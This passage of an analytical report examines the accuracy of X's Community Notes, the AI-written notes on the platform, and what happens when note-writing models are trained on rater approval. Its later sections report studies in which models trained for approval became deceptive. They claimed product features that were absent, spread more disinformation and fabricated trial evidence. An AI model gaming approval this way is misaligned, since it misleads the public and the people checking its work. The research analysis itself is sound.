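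The team found 657 notes on COVID-19 vaccination from the year to December 2023 and reviewed a random sample of 205. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, and agreed on the accuracy of 96% of notes before they discussed their differences. They judged 200 notes entirely accurate, four partially accurate and one inaccurate. The partially accurate notes concerned conclusions that scientists still debate.

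Given the sample size, the true share of entirely accurate notes could plausibly be between about 94% and 99%. That is still a strong result, and it supports Baxter's argument that people who usually disagree will rarely agree on an inaccurate note.

However, the result applies to a fairly easy task. Desai said the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation", and 37% of them concerned conspiracy theories. Writers can also cite a large body of published research on vaccines. Notes about a breaking news story or a disputed statistic could be much less accurate.

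The study also can't show how much of this accuracy is due to the bridging rule. The team probably sampled only published notes, since it drew from 45,783 notes and contributors proposed several times that many that year. If the unpublished vaccine notes were also about 97% accurate, the rule would have done little to filter out errors. To test this, experts would have to review published and unpublished notes without knowing which were which.

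### Comparisons with professional fact-checkers

Another way to check accuracy is to compare notes with the judgments of professional fact-checkers. Laprevotte cites research in which fact-checkers agreed with Birdwatch notes far more often than they disagreed. In laboratory experiments cited by Slaughter and colleagues, groups of only 15 people identified misinformation as accurately as professionals. But other work cited by Wojcik and colleagues found that even well-informed crowds did worse than professionals.

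Agreement between note writers and professional fact-checkers can be measured only on claims that both have checked, and they often check different ones. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* found notes on 20.5% of the X posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked, compared with 3% on Instagram. Some of the Instagram posts without notes made false claims about childhood vaccines, promoted nicotine pouches as healthy, or alleged fraud in New York City's mayoral vote.

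*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers. They generally saw notes as useful for simple, low-stakes claims but no substitute for professional work on difficult or contentious ones. Fact-checkers have an interest in this conclusion because platforms have been replacing them with notes. Still, X's low publication rates for notes on elections and immigration support their view of contentious claims.

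Readers seem to find Community Notes and professional fact-checks about equally convincing. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 people fictional posts about homelessness, followed by a correction that looked like either a Community Note or a post from Reuters Fact Check. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief in the false claims fell from 55.0 to 47.4 with the notes and from 55.4 to 49.2 with the Reuters posts. The difference between the groups was not significant, though a study this small could miss a modest one. Vu and Saling wrote both kinds of correction, so the experiment tests how persuasive the format is, not whether real notes are as accurate as real fact-checks.

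Notes also rely partly on professional fact-checking. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) analysed 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% linked to a fact-checking source, several times an earlier estimate of 1.2%. The share was 7% among notes rated Helpful and 1% among those rated Not Helpful. These links were especially common in notes on conspiracy theories and other broad narratives, which are hard to refute from scratch in a short note.

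Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes depend heavily on professional fact-checking. The figures support a weaker claim, since about 93% of Helpful notes did not link to a fact-check. Some writers may have read a fact-check but cited its original sources, so notes could depend on fact-checking more than the links suggest. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, notes on complicated claims will probably be harmed most.

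### The missing audit of AI-written notes

The vaccine study covered notes from 2023, well before X allowed AI systems to write them. Miller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Community Notes is accurate, but they evaluate the Community Writer by whether its notes are approved. There appears to be no adequate accuracy audit of AI-written notes, although AI systems now write about half of the notes X publishes.

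The available studies measure approval rates and source reputation rather than accuracy. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that 18.0% of 31,464 AI-written notes reached Helpful status, more than double the rate for notes by people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer and found that the websites it cited had somewhat better reputations than those cited by human writers, though a note can misreport a reputable source.

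Li and Bakker also compared the reasons raters gave for criticising notes. Among ratings below "helpful", raters marked AI-written notes "Incorrect" 24.0% of the time and human-written notes 22.6% of the time, a difference that was not significant. These figures are not error rates, because raters may be wrong and the percentages leave out everyone who rated a note helpful.

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found numerous AI-written notes with errors or missing context. One described an event in September 2025 as happening after Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, when he was serving a second term. Raters kept this note from being published. But most raters know who the president is, so the example is weak evidence of whether they would catch a less obvious mistake.

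In a proper audit, experts would check random samples of published notes by AI systems and by people on similar topics, without knowing who wrote them. Detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4% would require about 1,100 notes from each group. The Community Writer alone had about 3,600 notes rated Helpful in June 2026, so there are enough notes for such an audit.

### When all raters make the same mistake

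Suppose that q is the average rating a note would get if every rater knew the facts, after subtracting the baseline and the raters' generosity. If a false belief shifts everyone's rating by the same amount, b, then each rating, after the same subtraction, is:

q + b + individual error

Individual errors differ from rater to rater and tend to cancel out in the average. If they are typically about 0.29, as in the test by Goyal and colleagues, they typically shift the average of k ratings by about 0.29/√k. The shared error b is the same in every rating, so the score estimates q + b rather than q, however many people rate the note.

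Take a false note that informed raters would dislike, with a q of −0.1, but that a common misconception raises by 0.6. The average rating is then about 0.5. X's penalty holds the score down while ratings are few, so the expected score rises as more people rate the note:

| Ratings | Typical chance error in the average | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
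| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The note reaches the 0.40 threshold at 36 ratings. More ratings therefore make X more likely to publish this false note and make the result look more certain.

Bridging does remove one kind of error. If the two sides are equally far from the middle, the score is q plus the average of their errors, and the model attributes the difference between them to viewpoint. If one side rates a note 0.3 too high and the other rates it 0.3 too low, the errors cancel. Errors that don't cancel remain in the score, as these examples show, leaving out the penalties:

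| Note | q | Error on plus side | Error on minus side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, but one side rejects it | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| False, but both sides believe it | −0.10 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0.50 |
| True, but no rater can check it | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| False, but no rater can check it | −0.10 | +0.55 | +0.55 | 0.45 |

A note might cite official vote totals that one side refuses to trust. X then doesn't publish the note, so readers don't get a correct answer to a factual question.

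For the second case, suppose a post correctly says that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive, and a note wrongly disputes this with a link to a parenting website. Many people on both sides believe the myth, so they may rate the note helpful. Asking randomly chosen raters wouldn't help, because they are likely to believe it too. For the same reason, Laprevotte's finding that about 91% of ratings from a population sample marked published notes as "helpful" is evidence of broad approval, not of accuracy.

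In the last two cases, a note says that a drug trial used the wrong statistical method and links to a long technical appendix. None of the raters can follow the appendix, so they judge the note by its tone and the journal's reputation. The true and false versions look equally good and get the same score, so the score can't be used to tell which one is true.

Only a check from outside the crowd of raters can show how often shared errors affect which notes are published. The vaccine study was such a check. It found one inaccurate note in 205, so on that topic shared errors seem to have rarely led X to publish a false note. The study doesn't show how many true notes went unpublished because of shared errors.

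### Whether sources, experts and revision can correct it

A defender of bridging could reply that raters can draw on more than what they already believe. Notes include sources, experts can rate them, and X can revise or withdraw a note later. Each can reduce b, but only under certain conditions.

A source helps if raters open it, understand it and trust it. Of the vaccine notes, 49% cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7% cited sources of low credibility. But Borenstein and colleagues found that when notes linked to fact-checkers, raters more often praised the sources and also more often complained that sources were missing or unreliable. For raters who distrust fact-checkers, such a link may make an accurate note less convincing. A source also helps little with the drug-trial note, because raters can open the appendix but can't evaluate it.

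Experts could evaluate it, and under X's present rule a few might block a false note. Suppose 57 people, the median for a published note, have given the sugar note an average of 0.5 after the usual subtraction. If experts' ratings counted the same as anyone else's, four experts spread across both sides could bring the score below 0.40 by rating the note not helpful. If the average were 0.6, fourteen experts would be needed. But experts would have to find the note first. They would also have much more trouble rescuing a true note that one side rejects.

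Bozkurt and colleagues propose giving experts a separate role. AI would sort incoming claims, volunteers would handle the simpler ones, and professional fact-checkers would investigate the complex or high-stakes ones. The researchers based the proposal on interviews and did not test whether it would work. The proposal would bring back some of the gatekeeping that Community Notes was meant to avoid, and readers who distrust fact-checkers might stop trusting the notes.

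Experts also have limited time. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) counts 439 professional fact-checking projects worldwide in May 2024, while X published about 310 notes a day in the period Laprevotte studied. Professionals could hardly investigate every note thoroughly before it appeared, but they could regularly check a random sample. This would estimate the error rate on each topic without giving experts a veto over individual notes.

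Revision works best for mistakes that raters notice. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system drafts a note and revises it using raters' suggestions. If a draft is rated not helpful, the system writes another, and this continues until the note is stably rated helpful or X locks it after two weeks. This could fix a wrong date or a missing source. But if raters on both sides believe the sugar myth, they will approve the false note and the system won't revise it.

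New evidence can change raters' minds, but it may come too late. The AI account that wrote the false note about the MSNBC video later acknowledged the error and said the footage was from 2025, but screenshots of the note had already spread. Even a prompt correction may not reach everyone who saw the mistake. X's two-week lock can also leave a false note in place if the evidence against it takes longer than that to emerge.

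## Admitting AI writers and measuring their notes

X lets its most successful AI writers propose up to 500 notes a day. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the human writer with the most published notes in autumn 2025 proposed 443 in about eleven weeks. At 500 a day, a careless AI writer could use up ratings that other notes need. X therefore tests each AI writer before raters see its notes, then adjusts the writer's limit based on how raters receive them.

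### Trial notes and quotas

To register an AI writer, a developer needs a verified phone number and email address, and an X account that doesn't already belong to a contributor. The AI writer then produces trial notes, which the public can't see. According to X, each note can have at most 280 characters and must link to a source. Miller and colleagues describe three automated checks on the latest 50 trial notes:

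- At least 48 must have links that open.
- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 49.
- ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings, predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 15 notes must score above the lowest 20% of published notes, and at most 15 may score below the lowest 5%.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A link can open without supporting the note, and ClaimOpinion predicts raters' reactions without researching the claim. A neutral, fluent note with an invented statistic could pass all three.

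AI writers that complete the trial also rarely fail it. By June 2026, developers had entered 65 accounts in the trial. Thirteen never submitted 50 notes, and five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 15 passed but never proposed a note to raters. The remaining 32 proposed at least one, and 19 of those were still active.

After admission, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

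Suppose that an AI writer has 200 counted notes, and that raters found 30 helpful and 10 not helpful, and reached no verdict on 160. Its hit rate is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10%, so it may propose 50 notes a day. With 50 helpful, 10 not helpful and 140 undecided notes, its hit rate would be 20% and its limit would be 500. The limit rises much faster than the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
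|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

X calculates the hit rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a developer isn't penalised for covering posts that few people see. An AI writer can't propose more notes in a day than five times its recent daily average, which prevents sudden surges in volume. The limit falls to five notes a day if raters reject at least three of the last five notes that got a verdict, and to two a day if they reject at least eight of the last ten.

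This is a higher standard than most people meet. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, raters find 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The hit rate is the difference, 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be allowed to write about five notes a day.

The formula also gives larger quotas to AI writers that cover easy subjects, because undecided notes lower the hit rate. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.4% of notes about elections and 27.2% of notes about scams. At those rates, and with no rejected notes, an AI writer that covered only elections would have a quota of about 31 notes a day, while one that covered only scams would have a quota of 500. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes an AI writer built at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, to check claims about US politics, and expects it to have a low helpfulness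 rate because of its subject. A developer who wanted a larger quota would have good reason to avoid politics.

X also controls which posts AI writers see. It sorts posts into four feeds, mainly by how many users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned the post. New AI writers get only the smallest feed, which has about 428 posts a day. The largest has about 24,000, and to use it an AI writer needs at least 100 more notes rated helpful than not helpful in the past 90 days. Posts need fewer requests to enter the largest feed, so they reach it at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten for the smallest. New AI writers therefore tend to start work on a post later, which also affects how their notes compare with human ones.

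### Better ratings, fewer published notes

From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The AI writer proposed 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts, and the two sets of notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

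X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. But the AI notes received better ratings on average, and 1.1% of them got a Not Helpful verdict, compared with 4.1% of the human notes.

Much of this difference comes from timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. Later notes had less time to collect ratings, so the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

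X's intercept penalty lowers the score of a note with few ratings. Suppose two notes are equally good, with an average remainder of 0.55 after the software allows for raters' generosity and viewpoint. By the earlier formula, the note with 22 ratings scores 0.39, just below the required 0.40, and the note with 51 ratings scores 0.47, so X could publish only the second.

To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's scoring software on those. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. Between notes on the same post, the difference was 0.019, which is statistically significant but only about a twentieth of the score a note needs to be published. X would have published 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes, a difference that could easily be due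 to chance. Both figures are low because each note had only about eight ratings.

Other comparisons also suggest any advantage is small. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. When Li and Bakker limited that comparison to posts with both kinds of note, the figures were 23.9% and 27.0%, which was again not a significant difference.

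Raters therefore seem to have found the AI notes about as good as the human ones, or slightly better. X tells raters when a note is AI-written, so the study can't separate the effect of a note's text from the effect of its label. Raters who read two notes on a post may also judge the second by what they learned from the first.

Raters' reasons give some idea of what they liked. On the same posts, when raters found at least some merit in a note, they praised its sources 58.2% of the time if an AI wrote it and 51.2% if a human did. Among ratings below "helpful", raters called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for human notes. AI notes had their largest rating advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where writers can often find authoritative sources.

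### How the advantage varies with politics

A bridging system needs approval from both sides, so it matters who preferred the AI notes. Li and Bakker divided raters into three groups by rater factor and calculated the average share of helpful ratings per note:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Near the middle | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

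AI notes did better in all three groups, but by much less among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker also fitted a model that predicts the AI advantage from a rater's factor, f, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

A rater in the middle rates AI notes 0.104 higher than human notes on average, on the model's scale from 0 to 1. The squared term reduces this advantage towards both extremes, and the linear term reduces it further on the right. A rater at −0.6 favours AI notes by 0.088, but a rater at +0.6 favours human notes by 0.017. According to the formula, the advantage disappears at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left.

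A single curve may fit the most extreme raters poorly. But when Li and Bakker used the three groups in the model instead, the advantage among right-leaning raters was still only 0.012. The table shows a larger gap partly because it gives every note equal weight, however few people rated it.

The midpoint of the predicted differences for raters at −0.6 and +0.6 is 0.036. A note's helpfulness score is roughly the midpoint between the two sides, which helps explain why a rating advantage of 0.104 among centrists became a much smaller advantage in score.

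The choice of sources may explain some of the political difference. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters most, in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes. Human writers cited posts on X in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI. If raters on the right trust news organisations less, citing them would win AI notes less support from those raters, but the study didn't test this.

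### Why R Street found the opposite

R Street, a US policy institute, counted every note from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X published 18.0% of AI notes but only 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker had found that X published human notes more often. Both results can be correct, because the studies compared AI notes with different human notes:

| Study | AI notes published | Human notes published | Human notes included |
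|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Those on the same posts |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | Those on any post |

The large difference between the two human rates suggests that the choice of post matters a lot. AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including ones that few others will see or think misleading. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose, people did as well as AI writers in R Street's count. The same AI writer had a higher publication rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, even though human notes on the same posts did better than its own.

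R Street's human average also includes notes that X's rules bar from publication. All the AI notes called a post misleading, but 17.6% of the human notes said a post was not misleading. Without those notes, the human publication rate would be about 10.9% instead of 8.9%. The AI rate would still be considerably higher, but no longer double.

The label "human" is also imprecise, because R Street counted a note as AI-written only if it came through X's official interface for AI writers. CJR describes an account outside that interface that wrote more than 50,000 notes in a year, systematically warning about deceptive websites. An account this active could noticeably change the human average.

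R Street tried to separate quality from a shortage of ratings by looking only at notes that got a verdict. Of those, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated Helpful. But this measure leaves out about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human ones, and it doesn't correct for AI and human writers choosing different posts. For Li and Bakker's notes, where both wrote about the same posts, the same calculation gives 92% for AI and 81% for people, a gap about half as large.

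R Street also estimated that about 6,200 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would be published if more people rated them. This assumes that these notes are as good as those that got verdicts. Since raters may skip notes they don't find helpful, the true number is probably lower.

Performance also varied between AI writers. Among notes with a verdict, each of the seven writers with the most notes had a Helpful share above 86%, while two others had shares of 31.6% and 46.2%. Li and Bakker tested one research system, so their publication rate doesn't apply to AI writers in general. R Street's count is better evidence of how often X publishes AI notes. Li and Bakker's study is more useful for learning how raters compare AI and human notes on the same post.

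### AI writers' share of the system

AI writers produced 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day in autumn 2025, according to CJR. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* puts the average at 11% for December and about 18% for early January, and Indicator reported about 23% in early February. Mantzarlis, who compiled these figures, expected the share to reach half by December 2026. Indicator found that it did so in May, when eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of published notes over three weeks.

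The chart *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* shows a peak of 58.8% on 5 May and a seven-day average of 53.6% later that month. These figures include Collaborative Notes, which AI systems and people write together.

Miller and colleagues exclude Collaborative Notes from their data for June 2026. The Community Writer, which X's own team runs, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones that month. Its notes therefore had a publication rate about 1.6 times that of all other writers' notes combined. Part of this lead may again come from human notes that X's rules bar from publication.

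The Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings. For each published note, it needed about a quarter as many ratings as other writers did, partly because it deletes notes that start badly. R Street had found a similar pattern earlier, with 304 ratings per published AI note and 908 per published human note. Needing fewer ratings matters in a system short of them, but it doesn't mean the Community Writer's notes are four times as good. A writer can also save ratings by avoiding contested posts, where a note may receive many ratings without the raters agreeing.

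By June, the Community Writer had also overcome the timing disadvantage of Li and Bakker's AI writer. When it and another writer had both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it had deleted. Its notes received 55% of all views of published notes. Other AI writers still wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the two smallest feeds, where posts arrive later.

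Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-proposed notes, 30% had only human ones, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues say people wrote nothing on the posts with only AI notes because they found the AI note helpful and saw no need for another. That may be true of some posts, but the data don't show their reasons. Some people may never have seen the post, and others may have stopped writing notes because AI writers usually proposed one first.

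AI writers have increased the total number of published notes. Miller and colleagues report that X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers joined. However, much of that total came from the Community Writer, whose share was 52% in June. If its share was the same in September, then for every 100 notes published a day before AI writers joined, there were 186 in September, of which about 89 came from other writers. That would be a fall of about 11% among other writers. The fall among people would be larger, because some of those 89 notes came from other AI writers.

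AI writers may not have caused this fall. In R Street's data, people kept proposing 54,000–70,000 notes a month through March 2026, with no clear sign that AI writers were displacing them. Indicator reports that proposed notes had already dropped after X introduced its chatbot, Grok. Renault and colleagues, whose study Indicator describes, suggest users may ask a chatbot instead of writing or requesting a note. Whatever the cause, AI writers have partly replaced human output as well as adding to it.

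### What AI writers do badly

Raters' most common objection to AI notes is that they weren't needed. In R Street's data, they gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker found a larger difference on the same posts. Among ratings below "helpful", raters called AI notes unnecessary 36.6% of the time and human notes 25.7%.

Many of these notes are correct but miss the point of the post. R Street describes one that accurately identified the origin of a meme character, although the post was only a joke. Another correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months. At R Street's estimate of 90 seconds per rating, they spent about 6,900 hours on those ratings.

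AI writers can handle some jokes well. Among notes that mentioned satire or jokes, X published 25.9% of those by AI writers and 6.6% of those by people. R Street found these notes by searching their text for keywords, so the comparison mostly covers cases where the writer had recognised the joke and explained it. It doesn't measure how often AI writers take a joke literally.

AI-generated pictures and videos are another weak area. Li and Bakker's AI writer had almost no rating advantage on posts about them, probably because it had no specialised tools for detecting synthetic media. R Street reports that AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes and people in 13.3%, but these figures don't show how often the flags were correct.

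Some AI writers have also relied on outdated knowledge or invented sources. CJR found a note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term. Raters rejected it. An early version of Mahadevan's AI writer made up links, so the current one can cite only pages that a search has returned. This prevents invented links, but a note can still misrepresent the page it cites.

AI notes can also be harder to read than human notes. In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes averaged 36 words, compared with 27 for human notes, and scored at about a US tenth-grade level on a standard readability formula, compared with seventh grade. However, raters were no more likely to call the AI notes hard to understand, so the difference may matter more for the wider public than for people who volunteer to rate notes.

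AI writers also miss posts that need a note. Li and Bakker's AI writer skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because it judged that they didn't need one, but X later published human notes on 7.8% of those. The AI writer skipped another 6.9% of the retrieved posts because it couldn't find enough evidence, and X published human notes on 12.2% of those. In this second group, people wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts and 73% of the posts about AI-generated content, so they often thought they had evidence where the AI writer had found too little.

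## What happens when AI writers are trained to win approval

Developers can use ratings to train an AI writer as well as to judge it. Li and colleagues use the term "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for training a model to write notes with a diverse community's predicted or actual ratings as the reward. The method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots that often relies on a small group of people choosing between pairs of answers.

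### How ratings become a reward

Li and colleagues outline the method without reporting a test of it. It has four steps:

1. Developers train a reward model on past notes, so that it predicts how different kinds of raters would rate a new draft.
2. The AI writer produces several drafts for a post, and the reward model predicts the ratings for each one.
3. Software combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score.
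4. Training makes the AI writer more likely to produce drafts like those with the highest scores.

Suppose that a reward model predicts these average ratings for two drafts, that μ + i_u is 0.2 for every rater, and that the two sides are equally far from the middle:

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating from the plus side | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Predicted rating from the minus side | 0.7 | 0.4 |
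| Plain average if 80% of raters are on the plus side | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Expected helpfulness score, without penalties | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Training on the plain average would favour draft 2, because most raters are on the plus side, whereas training on the expected score favours draft 1, which both sides like.

The reward still measures approval. In the earlier notation, a helpfulness score estimates q + b, where q is the rating that informed raters would give and b is an error that raters share. A predicted score adds the reward model's own error, e, so the AI writer trains on q + b + e. Ratings from real people can reveal e, because the note scores lower than predicted, but they can't reveal b, because those people share the error. When people write notes, b comes mostly from what raters already believe. Training can also teach an AI writer wording that increases b, such as a confident tone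 or an impressive but irrelevant source.

How much this matters depends on how drafts vary in quality (q) and appeal (b). Suppose an AI writer produces three drafts and keeps the one with the highest q + b, and that q and b vary independently. If both typically vary by 0.10 between drafts, the chosen draft's q and b will each be about 0.06 above average. If q varies by only 0.05 and b by 0.15, q will be about 0.01 above average and b about 0.12, so almost all of the improvement is in appeal. Quality would fall if more accurate drafts tended to be less appealing, for instance because they admitted uncertainty.

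### How far the Community Writer already goes

X's own Community Writer uses approval data at almost every stage. Miller and colleagues describe these main components:

| Component | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Predicts whether a post will get a published note | Past posts and the statuses of their notes |
| CN Grok | Researches posts and drafts notes | Extra training of X's Grok model on Community Notes data |
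| ClaimOpinion | Picks the best of up to three drafts from each writing model | Past ratings and statuses |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Predicts whether raters will approve a draft | Extra training of Grok on Community Notes data |
| Recent Context Rejector | Discards drafts that repeat recent mistakes | The Community Writer's last 100 successes and 100 failures |
| Screenshot Rejector | Checks whether images and video in the post match the cited source | Screenshots of both |
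| Deletion Model | Withdraws notes that are unlikely to succeed | The first few ratings |

A second writing model, Grok 4.20, works from a detailed prompt instead of special training. Miller and colleagues say CN Grok's training uses what people previously found helpful. They don't specify whether it involves reinforcement learning, but the aim is the same either way.

On the largest feed in June 2026, the system started with 682,889 posts. The Notable Post Model kept 116,649 of them, and the writing models drafted notes for 76,787. After the rejectors removed most drafts, the Community Writer proposed notes on 8,981 posts, 946 of which got a published note.

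The process includes some checks on accuracy. Both writing models search the web and X, and they can decline to write a note if they don't find good enough sources. The Screenshot Rejector can catch a note that claims a video is old but links to a different video. However, the components trained on Community Notes data learn from ratings and statuses, neither of which establishes whether a note was true.

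The Deletion Model checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if it is very confident that the note will fail, and from the fifth rating on it can do so with less confidence. It takes into account which side the ratings came from and the reasons raters gave. Even so, three ratings are weak evidence if the first raters differ from raters overall. If 30% of all raters would reject a note, the first three will all reject it about 3% of the time. If the first raters are mostly fans of the post's author, and 60% of them would reject the note, all three will reject it about 22% of the time.

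Deleting a note before raters reach a Not Helpful verdict also protects the Community Writer's quota. An AI writer's quota depends on its hit rate, and a rejected note subtracts from that rate, while a deleted one only counts as a note without a success. Because of these deletions, the number of Not Helpful verdicts is a poor measure of how many bad notes an AI writer proposes.

### Persuasive but inaccurate notes

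Li and colleagues name four risks, the first of which is "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer learns to produce convincing, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong. They expect this risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 76,977 people which found that further training and prompting increased persuasiveness much more than model size alone.

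It is harder to show that models become more convincing without becoming more correct. An early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), reported this effect for questions about stories and for programming tasks. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with its setup. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions no longer had a clear answer, and the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could improve only by sounding more convincing.

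When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% (about what guessing would score) to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the experiment's settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They still accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

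Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the person giving approval couldn't see the truth. An AI shopping assistant recommended products to customers who could see only the prices. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, said that a product had the feature the customer wanted, before and after training for customer satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
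|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions and found that it still had much of the relevant information but had become less likely to report it.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the experiment closest to community feedback. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote social media posts about news articles, and an AI system playing 20 readers with different personalities chose between pairs of posts. The models then trained on the posts that most readers preferred. In the version that also taught the models to predict readers' comments, Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.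 Llama won 52.4% of its comparisons, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou also tested sales pitches and election messages. They measured five kinds of harmful behaviour in each of the two models, and it got worse in nine of the ten cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The reward was based on a simple majority of readers, so the study doesn't show how a bridging reward would have performed.

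A bridging reward could increase the pressure to mislead, because it gives the highest reward for winning over people who would normally object. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and persuade an AI juror to convict. The models had a fixed list of evidence, so fabrications were easy to spot. When training used a juror that initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Almost every trial then contained false information, compared with 73% when the juror started at 50%.

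The comparison with notes is imperfect because the juror was another AI model that couldn't look anything up, whereas raters can open a note's link, and people on the other side have a reason to look for mistakes. The experiments suggest that the result depends on what the people or models giving approval can check. A note about the date of a video resembles the test with full stories, because raters can compare the note with its source, while a note that relies on a technical appendix, like the earlier one about a drug trial, resembles the shopping assistant.

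Notes that mislead without saying anything false may be the hardest to catch. For example, a note could accurately quote one study but leave out ten that contradict it, and checking each sentence against its source would reveal no error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

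The remedies require a training signal other than approval. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on honest examples, and a reward penalty for misleading tactics. Improving a model's ability to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. A similar penalty could apply when a note cites a page that doesn't support its claim. Li and colleagues also suggest training AI writers to verify their own sources.

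No study has shown that AI writers on X are becoming less accurate as they get better at winning approval, but no one has yet done the audit that could reveal it.

### Bland notes and safe subjects

Li and colleagues warn that an AI writer trained only to maximise its predicted score would settle on one "optimally inoffensive" style. In a correction, a bland tone does little harm and may help. The bigger concern is which claims the AI would correct. Suppose a post about a protest gives the wrong date and falsely blames one party for the violence. A note that corrects only the date could win approval from both sides, while a note that corrects both claims might divide them, so an AI writer trained on scores would learn to correct only the date.

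The evidence on AI writers trained to win approval is indirect. R Street found that X published 15.8% of AI-written notes about politics and 5.7% of human-written ones. Neutral wording may have won over both sides, or AI writers may have picked the easier political claims. R Street's keyword searches can't separate the two explanations. Raters were also about 11 percentage points less likely to criticise AI notes as opinion or speculation than human ones.

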